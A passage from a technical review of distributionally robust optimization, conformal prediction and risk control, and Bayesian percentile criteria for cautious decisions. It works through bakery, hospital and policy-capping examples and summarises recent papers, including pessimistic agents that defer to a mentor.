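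This radius seems the best of Lam's for getting a valid bound on the loss of the chosen decision. It takes more work to compute, because it depends on the loss function and has to be recalculated for each new problem. The theorem assumes that the loss does not vary too much between decisions, and it holds only in the limit of large samples.

### Wasserstein balls that shrink faster

The same idea removes the exponent 1/d from Wasserstein balls. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes earlier work by Jose Blanchet and co-authors, who looked for the smallest ball that probably contains at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, with the right optimal decision. For a fixed number of uncertain quantities, the radius can then shrink as 1/√n as the sample grows, so halving it takes four times as much data whether there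 are three quantities or twenty.

That result holds in the limit of large samples, and how large the sample must be may depend on the number of quantities. Gao proves a version for finite samples. If the radius is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability the true expected loss of every decision is at most its worst-case expected loss over the ball plus a remainder of order 1/n. This can hold even when the true distribution lies far outside the ball, because the bound only has to cover the sampling error of the average losses, which shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Gao's conditions rule out some distributions and loss functions, and the constants still depend on the number of quantities, though only mildly in the applications Gao studies.

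Gao also shows that a Wasserstein ball penalises the slope of the loss. With the ordinary distance, the worst case adds at most the radius times the steepest slope. For the bakery, that slope is 3 however many trays it makes, so the ball did not affect the choice.

In the version based on squared movements, the penalty depends on the root mean square of the slope. A small fall in demand reduces sales on every day if the bakery makes 30 loaves, but only on 60 percent of days if it makes 20. The penalty is therefore 3 times the radius for 30 loaves and about 2.3 times the radius for 20, and the bakery switches to 20 loaves at a radius of about 3. This ball penalises decisions that are sensitive to small changes in the data, whereas a divergence ball penalises decisions whose results varied a lot in the data. A user who worries about measurement errors in demand might reasonably prefer the ball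 based on squared movements.

To set the radius for a particular dataset, a user needs the constants as well as the 1/√n rate. Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation.

### The least cautious rule with rare disappointments

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) starts without an ambiguity set. It considers all rules that predict the expected cost of each decision from the observed frequencies and then pick the decision with the lowest prediction. The only restriction on the predictions is that they change continuously with the frequencies. A disappointment occurs when the true expected cost of the chosen decision is higher than predicted. The probability of disappointment must fall at least as fast as e^(−rn) as the sample size n grows, where the user chooses the rate r, and this must hold whatever the true distribution. The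 goal is to find the rule with the lowest predicted costs that meets this requirement.

They prove that the answer is distributionally robust optimization over a relative-entropy ball of radius r. No other rule that meets the requirement gives a lower predicted cost for its chosen decision on any dataset. This result is striking because the problem is stated without reference to a worst case. The proof relies on Sanov's theorem, under which the probability of observing frequencies near p̂ in n samples from the true distribution p falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p).

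1. If the true distribution is in the ball, the predicted cost of every decision is at least its true cost. A disappointment therefore requires D to exceed r, and by Sanov's theorem the probability of that falls at least as fast as e^(−rn).
2. Now suppose that another rule predicts a lower cost for some frequencies p̂. The ball around p̂ then contains a distribution under which the decision that rule picks costs more than predicted, and we can choose one with D slightly below r.
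3. If that distribution were the truth, frequencies close to p̂ would occur with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn). The other rule would disappoint on all of those datasets, so it breaks the requirement.

The direction of the relative entropy determines whether the ambiguity set can include outcomes that do not appear in the data. Many earlier papers used Σ p ln(p/p̂), which excludes such outcomes, while the ball of Van Parys and colleagues includes them. Suppose the earlier option, which loses 999 in one case out of 1,000 and otherwise pays 1, has a record of 400 trials without a loss. The earlier divergence only allows observed outcomes to be reweighted, so the worst case is 1 at every radius. With r = 0.0048, which is 3.84/(2n), the ball that includes unseen outcomes gives a worst case of −3.8, below the true value of 0. The user still has to know that a loss of 999 is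 possible, because the method requires a list of all outcomes.

The theorem assumes independent observations and a finite number of outcomes. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) extends it to several kinds of dependent data, such as daily demand that depends on the previous day's, and to some families of continuous distributions. The shape of the best set then depends on the process that generates the data.

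The main difficulty is that r stays fixed as the data grow, so the margin stays at about √(2r) standard deviations while sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose the bakery sets r to 0.038, which gives a margin of about 1.96 standard errors after 50 days. The worst-case profit is then 30.3 for 20 loaves and 29.6 for 30, so the bakery makes 20. This is reasonable, since the observed advantage of 30 loaves is 2, with a standard error of 2.1.

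If the frequencies are the same after 5,000 days, the advantage of 30 loaves is still 2, but its standard error is only 0.21. The worst-case profits have not changed, so the bakery keeps making 20 loaves and earns about 2 a day less than it would with 30. Its safety margin is now 19.6 standard errors, and the requirement on disappointments limits their probability to the order of e^(−192), or about 10^(−83). The earlier calculation that balanced caution against the cost of errors would give a failure probability of about 0.004 for a record of this length.

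A fixed r might suit a decision where a single disappointment would be ruinous, but it is far too cautious for ordinary inference. Letting the radius shrink as 1/n, as Lam does, reduces the caution, but the optimality theorem does not cover that case. The finite-sample guarantee of Van Parys and colleagues, which limits the probability of disappointment to (n + 1)^k e^(−rn) for k outcomes, is not much help either. Bringing this limit down to 0.05 for the bakery takes a margin of about 5.4 standard errors after 50 days and 7.6 after 5,000, compared with 2.45 for a ball that contains the true distribution in 95 percent of large samples.

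The word "optimal" also applies only to the predicted cost and not to the decision, as the bakery's choice after 5,000 days shows.

### Radii learned from held-out data

None of the radii so far change between quiet and turbulent days. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains one neural network to forecast a few possible outcomes and another to choose a Wasserstein radius around the forecast. The training pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of the forecast error under current conditions, and also rewards small radii and good decisions.

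Guo tested the method on daily investments in 20 large US companies over 515 held-out days. In this problem, the worst-case return is the forecast return minus the radius times the length of the vector of portfolio weights. This vector is shortest when the weights are equal, so a larger radius spreads the money more evenly.

| Method | Annual return, percent | Largest fall in value, percent |
|---|---|---|
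| Equal amounts in all shares | 6.9 | 18.7 |
| Forecast with no radius | −25.2 | 47.3 |
| Forecast with a fixed radius | 27.5 | 14.9 |
| Forecast with a learned radius | 26.3 | 15.0 |

Having a radius made an enormous difference, but it mattered very little whether the radius was learned, even though the learned one was 31 percent smaller on average. A single test period of about two years is not enough to tell which radius is better.

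The learned radius covered the actual forecast error on 75.5 percent of days, short of the 90 percent target. Guo attributes the shortfall to training that also rewarded smaller radii and better decisions. When Guo removed the calibration term from training, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6 percent a year. The target also concerns a single day's returns, so meeting it would not mean that the ball contains the true distribution, or its expected return, 90 percent of the time. Guo suggests adjusting the radius afterwards with a conformal method if strict coverage matters.

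*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses held-out data to change the centre and shape of the ball as well. An ordinary ball around a biased forecast must be at least as large as the bias to contain the true distribution, however much data there is. The method first finds where each held-out outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, 10 percent of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10 percent level, and so on for every level. If 30 percent fall below it in some conditions, the forecast gives low outcomes too little probability there. The method estimates a correction for all levels and applies it to every distribution in the ball.

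They prove that a valid radius can then shrink towards zero as the estimate of the correction improves and the number of simulated scenarios grows. In their simulations and in an application to power outages, the method had lower regret than using Wasserstein balls centred on the original forecast or on a retrained one.

This guarantee is stronger than any a training target can provide, but it requires the outcome to be a single number within a known range, and the held-out records to be independent of one another and of the data used to build the forecast. The user also needs a bound on the error of the estimated correction in the conditions at hand. Standard estimation methods have such bounds, but these reintroduce assumptions about how smoothly the correction varies with those conditions, and often include unknown constants.

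## Conformal prediction and risk control in cautious decisions

Guo's learned radius missed its coverage target because the training also rewarded other things. Conformal prediction avoids this by setting the size of a set after training, using held-out data. Vladimir Vovk and co-authors developed it from the late 1990s. It works with any prediction model and requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

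### Ranking a new case among old ones

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps n labelled records out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose a model gives a probability for each of a patient's possible diagnoses.

1. Give each calibration record a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 records and α = 0.05, this is the 95th.
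3. For a new patient, compute the score that each diagnosis would have if it were correct. The prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is at most the threshold.

A threshold of 0.95, for example, keeps every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 5 percent.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration records and the new case is equally likely. Independent records from one population satisfy this. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration records, its rank is 95 or lower with probability 95/100, and in those cases it does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct diagnosis. This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, so a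 poor model leads to large sets but not to low coverage.

If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives a rank higher than n, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every diagnosis. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 19 calibration records when α is 0.05 and at least 999 when α is 0.001.

The theorem guarantees 95 percent coverage with only 19 calibration records, but that figure is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. With 19 records, the threshold is the highest score, and coverage for later patients is below 90 percent for about 14 percent of calibration sets. With 999 records, coverage typically differs from 95 percent by less than one percentage point.

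More records make the coverage steadier, but they do not shrink the prediction set to a point. If recovery times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 days, a 95 percent interval for the next patient extends 19.6 days either side of the mean, even if the hospital knows the distribution exactly. A 95 percent interval for the mean extends about 1 day either side after 400 patients and 0.1 days after 40,000. Only better information about the individual patient, such as a new test, can narrow the interval for that patient.

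### When to plan for the worst outcome in the set

Kiyani and colleagues prove that planning for the worst outcome in the prediction set is optimal for a decision-maker who cares about a quantile of utility. This decision-maker wants a lower bound on utility for each case, and wants the bounds to be as high as possible on average while holding with probability at least 1 − α overall. If the decision-maker knows only the sets and their average coverage, and α is below 0.5, no other rule does better under the least favourable distribution.

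Their second theorem is more surprising, because it shows that such a person loses nothing by relying on sets, provided the sets suit the decision:

1. Take the best policy that someone who knew the whole distribution could choose, together with the figure it guarantees for each patient.
2. For each patient, let the set contain every diagnosis for which that policy's treatment achieves the guaranteed figure. These sets contain the actual diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, because that is what the guarantee means.
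3. The worst-outcome rule could choose the same treatment from this set, so it guarantees at least as much.

These prediction sets depend on the utilities, so a set good for choosing a drug may be bad for deciding whom to admit. Kiyani and colleagues approximate the sets with any prediction model, then calibrate a single number so that coverage holds in finite samples.

The table gives a small example with invented losses, where lower is better. The patient's prediction set contains a viral and a bacterial infection but not sepsis, and α is 0.05.

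| Action | Viral | Bacterial | Sepsis | Worst loss in set | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 | 88.0 |
| Prescribe tablets | 5 | 10 | 900 | 10 | 54.5 |
| Admit | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30.5 |

The worst-outcome rule selects tablets, which keep the loss to 10 or less if the set contains the true diagnosis. It would still select tablets if the loss from using them to treat sepsis were nine million instead of 900, because sepsis is outside the set.

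The last column comes from Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, who assume that the decision maker cares about expected loss. If the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α for this particular patient, the least favourable distribution puts probability 1 − α on the worst diagnosis inside the set and α on the worst one outside. The expected loss is then

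worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. For tablets this is 10 + 0.05 × 890 = 54.5, so the rule admits the patient. Wang and Dobriban report that their method made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-outcome rule, particularly when errors outside the set were costly.

Both rules use only the prediction set, so they ignore how probable each diagnosis in it is. Suppose the model gives one patient probabilities of 94 percent for a viral infection, 5.9 percent for a bacterial one and 0.1 percent for sepsis, and gives a second patient 60, 37 and 3 percent. With a threshold of 0.95, both patients have the same prediction set. If the probabilities are right, the expected losses are as follows.

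| Action | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 3.4 | 44.8 |
| Prescribe tablets | 6.2 | 33.7 |
| Admit | 30.0 | 30.3 |

The hospital should send the first patient home and admit the second. The worst-outcome rule gives tablets to both, and Wang and Dobriban's rule admits both. Hullman and colleagues object more generally that a prediction set does not show how credible each of its members is. The worst-outcome rule also changes abruptly. Sepsis has no effect on the decision at a probability of 4.9 percent, but at 5.1 percent the rule selects treatment as if sepsis were the only possibility that mattered.

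Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities suit people who maximise expected utility. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, diagnoses given a 3 percent chance are correct 3 percent of the time. Acting as if these were the true probabilities gives at least as much expected utility as any other rule based on the forecasts alone.

Calibrated probabilities are hard to get. Neural network outputs often are not calibrated, and Hullman and colleagues note that strong forms of calibration need impractical amounts of data when there are even moderately many labels. If the first patient's risk of sepsis is really 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, sending them home has an expected loss of about 32, slightly worse than admission. A hospital that has checked that its probabilities are calibrated should use them, including for rare diagnoses. If errors outside the set can be disastrous,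 a hospital that has not checked is better off with Wang and Dobriban's rule than with the worst-outcome rule.

### Controlling other losses

Coverage, like δ, limits only how often failures happen. Conformal risk control, due to Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors, limits the expected size of a loss instead. The user has a setting λ, with higher values more cautious, and a loss between 0 and B. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

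(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 records, B = 1 and α = 0.10, the calibration losses can total at most 9, which keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below 0.10. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the truth and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The loss could also be the share of a patient's conditions missing from a list, which never rises as the list grows.

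The proof compares the chosen setting with one that nobody can compute:

1. Let λ* be the setting the method would pick if it used the new case's actual losses instead of B. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at λ* is their average, which is at most α.
2. The actual loss is never above B, so the chosen setting is at least as cautious as λ*.
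3. If more caution never increases the loss, the loss at the chosen setting is no higher than at λ*.

The last step fails for some common losses. Suppose an answer contains three true claims and one false one, and a stricter filter removes two of the true ones. The share of false claims rises from 25 to 50 percent.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such losses. Their version starts at the safest setting and moves towards riskier ones, stopping before the adjusted average first exceeds α. They prove that the expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the setting, and ε is how much the chosen setting moves, on average, when one record replaces another.

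A counterexample from the paper shows why the extra term is needed. With α = 0.10 and B = 0.15, take three records with these losses:

| Record | Riskiest setting | Second | Third | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

When any two records are used for calibration and the third is the new case, the method always picks the setting at which the new case has a loss of 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.15 instead of 0.10. This is selection bias again, because the method picks each of these settings only when the record with the highest loss at that setting is missing from the calibration data.

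### Capping how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Many losses have no caution setting at all. A drug either harms a patient or it does not, and no threshold changes that. Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust how often the policy takes each action. They start from a safe policy, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy that may not be safe. The capped policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

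min(optimized probability, β × safe probability).

The cap β limits the likelihood ratio, which is an action's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the safe one. For example, the safe policy might give treatment A to 90 percent of patients and B to 10 percent, while the optimized policy gives A to 20 percent and B to 80 percent.

| Cap β | Percentage given A | Percentage given B |
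|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 |

An obvious way to choose β is to estimate the harm at each cap and take the highest cap that looks safe, but this favours caps whose harm the data happen to understate. The method adds a safety margin:

1. Start at the smallest cap, and give each past patient an importance weight for the capped policy.
2. Add an imaginary patient with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and compute the weighted average loss.
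3. Raise the cap step by step, and keep the last value before the average exceeds α.

Suppose the safe policy gave A to 360 patients and harmed 18 of them, and gave B to 40 and harmed 8. With α = 0.10, the search stops at a cap of 0.82, where 29 percent of patients get B. Without the imaginary patient, 33 percent would get B. The optimized policy would harm an estimated 17 percent of patients.

Rejection sampling then applies the cap. The software draws a treatment from the optimized policy, always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.10, and draws again after a rejection. On average it needs 3.6 draws per patient, and 29 percent of the accepted treatments are B. With two treatments, the hospital could calculate the shares directly. But when an action is a paragraph of text or a protein sequence, there are too many possible actions to add up their probabilities, and rejection sampling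 doesn't require that sum. For small caps, drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance probabilities is usually more efficient.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in the cap when one record replaces another. If ε is 0.02, the limit in the example is 0.118 instead of 0.10. The choice of a likelihood-ratio cap matters for this proof, because a small relative change in β can change an action's probability by at most the same factor. The user can therefore be sure that the policy responds smoothly to β, whereas the earlier theorem needs a smooth loss, which depends on the outside world. The cap itself can still be unstable when the data on an action are thin. If one more of the 40 patients on B had suffered harm, it would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.68.

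The guarantee also holds only on average over datasets. Suppose the true harm rates are 5 percent for A and 20 percent for B, and datasets differ only in how many of the 40 patients on B were harmed. The capped policy's true harm rate is then 10.0 percent on average, but it is above 10 percent in about 44 percent of datasets. If B harms only five of the 40, the method gives B to 51 percent of patients and the true harm rate is 12.7 percent. Seldonian algorithms limit how often the true harm rate exceeds the target, which makes them more cautious. But as Prinster and colleagues point out, a Seldonian algorithm can only approve or reject the policy it finds, while the cap can make an unsafe policy usable.

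The first experiment tests only the extended risk control, with no policy to cap, on false claims in answers to 4,851 medical questions. A filter removed claims to which the language model assigned low confidence. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below the limit for all 20 limits tried, from 0.5 to 10 percent. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. However, the language model that wrote the answers also judged which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers, so the limit applies to the share of claims that the model judged false.

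In the second experiment, a learner chose records to add to its training data from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It prioritized records it was uncertain about, and the researchers had made unusual records more likely to violate an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the cap kept violations at the target while prediction errors fell, sometimes below those of the uncapped learner. Calibration started with only about ten records.

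The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for proteins. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 percent. The cap controlled this share, and limits above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Allowing 60 percent failures makes sense in a simulated laboratory but is little guide to settings where failures hurt people. In a further test on a two-dimensional search problem, a standard optimizer's violation rate exceeded a limit of 0.4 at all three settings without the cap and stayed well below it with the cap.

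The theorem does not fully cover the runs with several rounds. Computing the exact weights would require summing over every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The experimental results suggest that this works well enough on these problems.

### Calibrating an offline learner

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies split conformal prediction to offline reinforcement learning. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state using only recorded actions. The estimate is near the average value of those actions when the parameter τ is 0.5, and near the value of the best one when τ is close to 1. UNIQ trains several value networks and lowers τ in states where they disagree.

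UNIQ uses a conformal step to scale the disagreement between its networks. For each held-out transition, it computes the absolute difference between the value of the current state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the disagreement by roughly the 90th percentile of these differences.

If the networks do not change after calibration, a fresh transition from the same dataset will have a difference below this threshold with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee does not bound the error in the values themselves, because a value function can be consistent from one step to the next and still be wrong. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 100 to every value changes each difference by at most 1. The guarantee also does not cover states that only the new policy would visit. Upadhyay argues that disagreement will rarely exceed the threshold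 in familiar states, since disagreement and the differences both tend to be large in unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but the theorem proves nothing about disagreement. The paper describes the threshold as a global rescaling.

UNIQ also subtracts κ times the uncalibrated disagreement from the values, and the user sets κ for each task. It averaged 85.2 over nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for a method with many more critics.

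The comparisons within UNIQ give little evidence that the conformal step improves scores. On four tasks with one run each, the full method averaged 59.4, while a version with a single network, and so no disagreement between networks, averaged 59.1. On one Hopper task with κ = 1, the calibrated version scored 13.7 and the uncalibrated version 16.1. Upadhyay reports that removing calibration cut the score on this task from 59.3 to 16.1, but the 59.3 comes from a run with κ = 0.

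### Coverage on average and coverage for each case

Average coverage can be high even when coverage for a minority is poor. If coverage is 99 percent for 90 percent of patients and 59 percent for the other 10 percent, the average is 95 percent. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe conformal sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each patient without assumptions about the distribution.

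The quantile objective of Kiyani and colleagues can even favour uneven coverage. Suppose treatment gives half of all patients a utility of 90 with probability 0.9 and 20 otherwise, and always gives the rest 60. With 95 percent coverage for each group, the guaranteed utilities are 20 and 60, which average 40. With 90 percent coverage for the first group and 100 percent for the second, overall coverage is still 95 percent, but the guaranteed utilities are 90 and 60, which average 75. The optimal policy therefore lets the guarantee fail for one in ten patients in the first group, which a hospital might accept but should know about.

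Decision rules that select cases by their prediction sets make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital discharges the 200 patients out of 1,000 whose set contains only a viral infection. If the sets are wrong for 40 of these patients and 10 of the other 800, coverage is 95 percent overall but only 80 percent among the patients sent home.

Choosing between treatments causes no such problem if the set lists diagnoses and the utility of each treatment for each diagnosis is known, because one correct set then gives a valid worst case for every treatment. If each of k treatments has its own set of possible outcomes, though, the chosen treatment's set could miss the true outcome with probability up to k × α. Keeping that probability to at most α with a union bound would require an error level of α/k for each set.

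A similar issue arises when the data determine the form of an ambiguity set. In *Which Directions Matter?*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) choose a few directions of possible error from a long list and then set a radius. Setting a radius valid for every choice of up to five directions out of 100 requires about 4,400 records when α and δ are both 0.05. Split conformal calibration requires only 19, but the analyst must choose the directions using separate data.

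A hospital can get coverage for particular groups by naming them in advance and calibrating each one separately, with at least 19 records per group for α = 0.05. It can do the same for discharged patients by fixing the discharge rule using other data, then calibrating new sets on held-out patients whom the rule would have sent home. If the rule discharges one patient in five, the hospital needs about 95 held-out records to find 19 such patients. For α = 0.001, it would need about 5,000 held-out records.

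## Bayesian posterior quantiles and frequentist bounds compared

A hospital with too few records to calibrate every group separately may still know a lot about treatments in general. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown success rate, and update it with the data to get a posterior. The posterior quantile at level δ is the value that the success rate exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ. A cautious rule can rank options by this quantile instead of a lower confidence bound.

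### Two different guarantees

A frequentist lower bound exceeds the true success rate for at most a fraction δ of possible datasets, whatever that rate is. A posterior quantile instead treats the data as fixed and the rate as random, as Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. Given the prior and the data, the rate lies below the δ-quantile with probability δ.

Suppose a treatment succeeds in all of its first 10 trials, and δ is 0.05.

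| Method | Lower bound | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.613 | 1 − √(ln 20/20) |
| Exact binomial | 0.741 | 0.05^(1/10) |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 0.762 | 0.05^(1/11) |

The exact bound is the rate p at which ten successes in a row have a 5 percent probability, so p¹⁰ = 0.05. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below p is p¹¹, so the prior has the same effect here as one extra success.

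If the true rate is 0.76, ten successes in ten trials occur in 6.4 percent of datasets, and the posterior quantile is too high in all of them. If the true rate is above 0.762, the quantile is never too high, because 0.762 is the largest value it can take with ten trials. Its error rate is exactly 5 percent only when averaged over the prior. The exact bound has an error rate of at most 5 percent for every true rate, and Hoeffding's bound has one below about 1.6 percent.

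Posterior quantiles, like the posterior means in Smith and Winkler's remedy, need no correction for the number of options searched, whereas frequentist bounds need a union bound or a similar correction. This difference matters when comparing option A (280 successes in 400 trials) with option B (32 in 40).

| Method, δ = 0.05 in total | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.632 | 0.585 | A |
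| Exact binomial | 0.652 | 0.644 | A |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 0.661 | 0.676 | B |
| Posterior quantile, prior mean 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.612 | A |

The last row uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05. The union bound explains why the exact bounds favour A and the uniform prior favours B. Without it, each option would get the full 5 percent, and the exact bounds would be 0.660 and 0.668, which also favour B.

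For an option that nobody has tried, the prior alone sets the bound. The 5 percent quantile is 0.05 under the uniform prior and 0.518 under the normal prior with mean 0.60. If the normal prior's mean is 0.80 instead, the untried option's quantile is 0.718 and A's is 0.683, so the rule ranks the untried option above A, which had 280 successes in 400 patients. That ranking could be reasonable if the prior summarises hundreds of similar treatments, but not if the prior is a guess.

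### Maximising a posterior quantile over many steps

In sequential problems, this approach is called the percentile criterion. The best policy under this criterion is the one with the largest y such that its expected total reward is at least y with posterior probability 1 − δ. Setting δ to 0.5 maximises the median expected total reward, and setting it to 0 maximises the worst case.

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied the criterion in 2010. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) reports that they saw two advantages over maximising the average: the policy is less likely to fail badly because of model errors, and a low y is a sign that people should collect more data before deployment. Delage and Mannor also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

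Petrik and Russell approximate it with an ambiguity set for each state and action:

1. Draw many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior.
2. For each state and action, centre a ball on the average next-state probabilities. Enlarge it until it contains a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
3. Find the policy with the best worst case when the probabilities for each state and action can lie anywhere in their ball.

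These balls are credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence regions. With posterior probability 1 − δ, the worst case is a lower bound for every policy at once, which is more than the criterion requires. The planner uses only one value function, which is fixed given the data, so the bound has to hold only for that function. Petrik and Russell therefore propose a second method that alternates between planning and fitting smaller sets to the value functions found so far.

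In a test on a single transition to five possible states, with a target error rate of 5 percent, credible regions and Hoeffding sets gave a bound that was too high in none of 200 simulated datasets, while the other method's error rate was close to 5 percent. On two complete decision problems, all the methods had an error rate of 0 percent, so even the smaller sets were too cautious.

An ambiguity set's shape can matter more than its volume. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with posterior mean probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. With δ = 0.2, an evenly weighted set guarantees a return of −0.06, while a set of about the same volume that is narrower in the direction of the −1 outcome guarantees 0.16.

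Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid constructing an explicit ambiguity set. For each action, their method uses posterior draws to compute the posterior quantile of the reward plus the discounted next value. It picks the action with the highest quantile in each state and repeats until the values converge. With S states, using a level of δ/S in each state keeps the total failure probability at δ, because the chosen policy takes only one action per state.

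In the three-outcome example, the reported return is 0.17 for the quantile and 0.025 for a credible region. The exact quantile is 0.153, slightly below the reported 0.17 and the 0.16 from the reshaped set. Sampling error in the posterior draws probably explains the difference, and a user who needs a strict guarantee would have to allow for that error.

Lobo and colleagues also prove that credible regions stay too large even with plenty of data. Their direct method is equivalent to using an ambiguity set with a radius of z posterior standard deviations, where z is the normal quantile. Any credible region must be larger than this set in at least one direction, by a factor of at least about √q/z, where q is the chi-square quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Lam found a similar gap between the set size needed to contain a whole distribution and the size needed to bound one average.

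| Possible next states S | Ratio of radii at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 6.7 |

The ratio is smaller at stricter levels. For 50 states, it is 5.0 at the 5 percent level and 3.0 at the 0.1 percent level, which is the level required for each state to give a total δ of 0.05.

The experiments compared the 5 percent quantile of each policy's return on three problems. Higher is better.

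| Method | River swimming, 5 states | Inventory, 30 states | Pest control, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quantile | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible regions, optimised shape | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible regions, plain | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

Plain credible regions caused little loss with five states and much more with 30 or 50. Optimising their shape recovered nearly all of the loss on the inventory problem, so the theoretical ratio overstates the practical loss there. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so these results depend on the prior being right.

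### The worst of the most probable worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a credible set to a far more general problem. Their idealised agent has a countable list of world models, in which the next observation can depend on the entire history. It selects models in descending order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models.

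This worst case can be lower than the posterior quantile. Suppose four models have posterior probabilities of 60, 32, 4.5 and 3.5 percent, and a policy's values under them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. With β = 0.95 the agent takes the first three models, so its worst case is 0.1. The 5 percent quantile is 0.7, because the value is at least 0.7 with probability 95.5 percent.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

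Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, a high enough β makes it as likely as desired that the agent never causes the event for the first time. Designers do not have to specify the event in advance, which is useful when they cannot list everything that might go wrong.

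These results hold only if the true world is on the list with positive prior probability and the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The general version is also impossible to compute in practice. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve its properties, but they don't prove that any will.

### Whether to plan for the worst case at all

All of these methods assume that uncertainty should count against an option. The best-known argument for a worst-case rule is a set of axioms for preferences that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if they ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

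One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Another says that mixing both options with the same sure outcome does not change their ranking. People who maximise expected utility under a single distribution accept a stronger axiom, that mixing both options with any third option does not change their ranking.

The percentile criterion satisfies neither view. Suppose the posterior probability is 92 percent that treatments C and D both work, 4 percent that only C works, and 4 percent that only D works. A treatment that works has a value of 1.

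| Choice | Posterior average | Worst case | 5 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on C, or everyone on D | 0.96 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the patients on each | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

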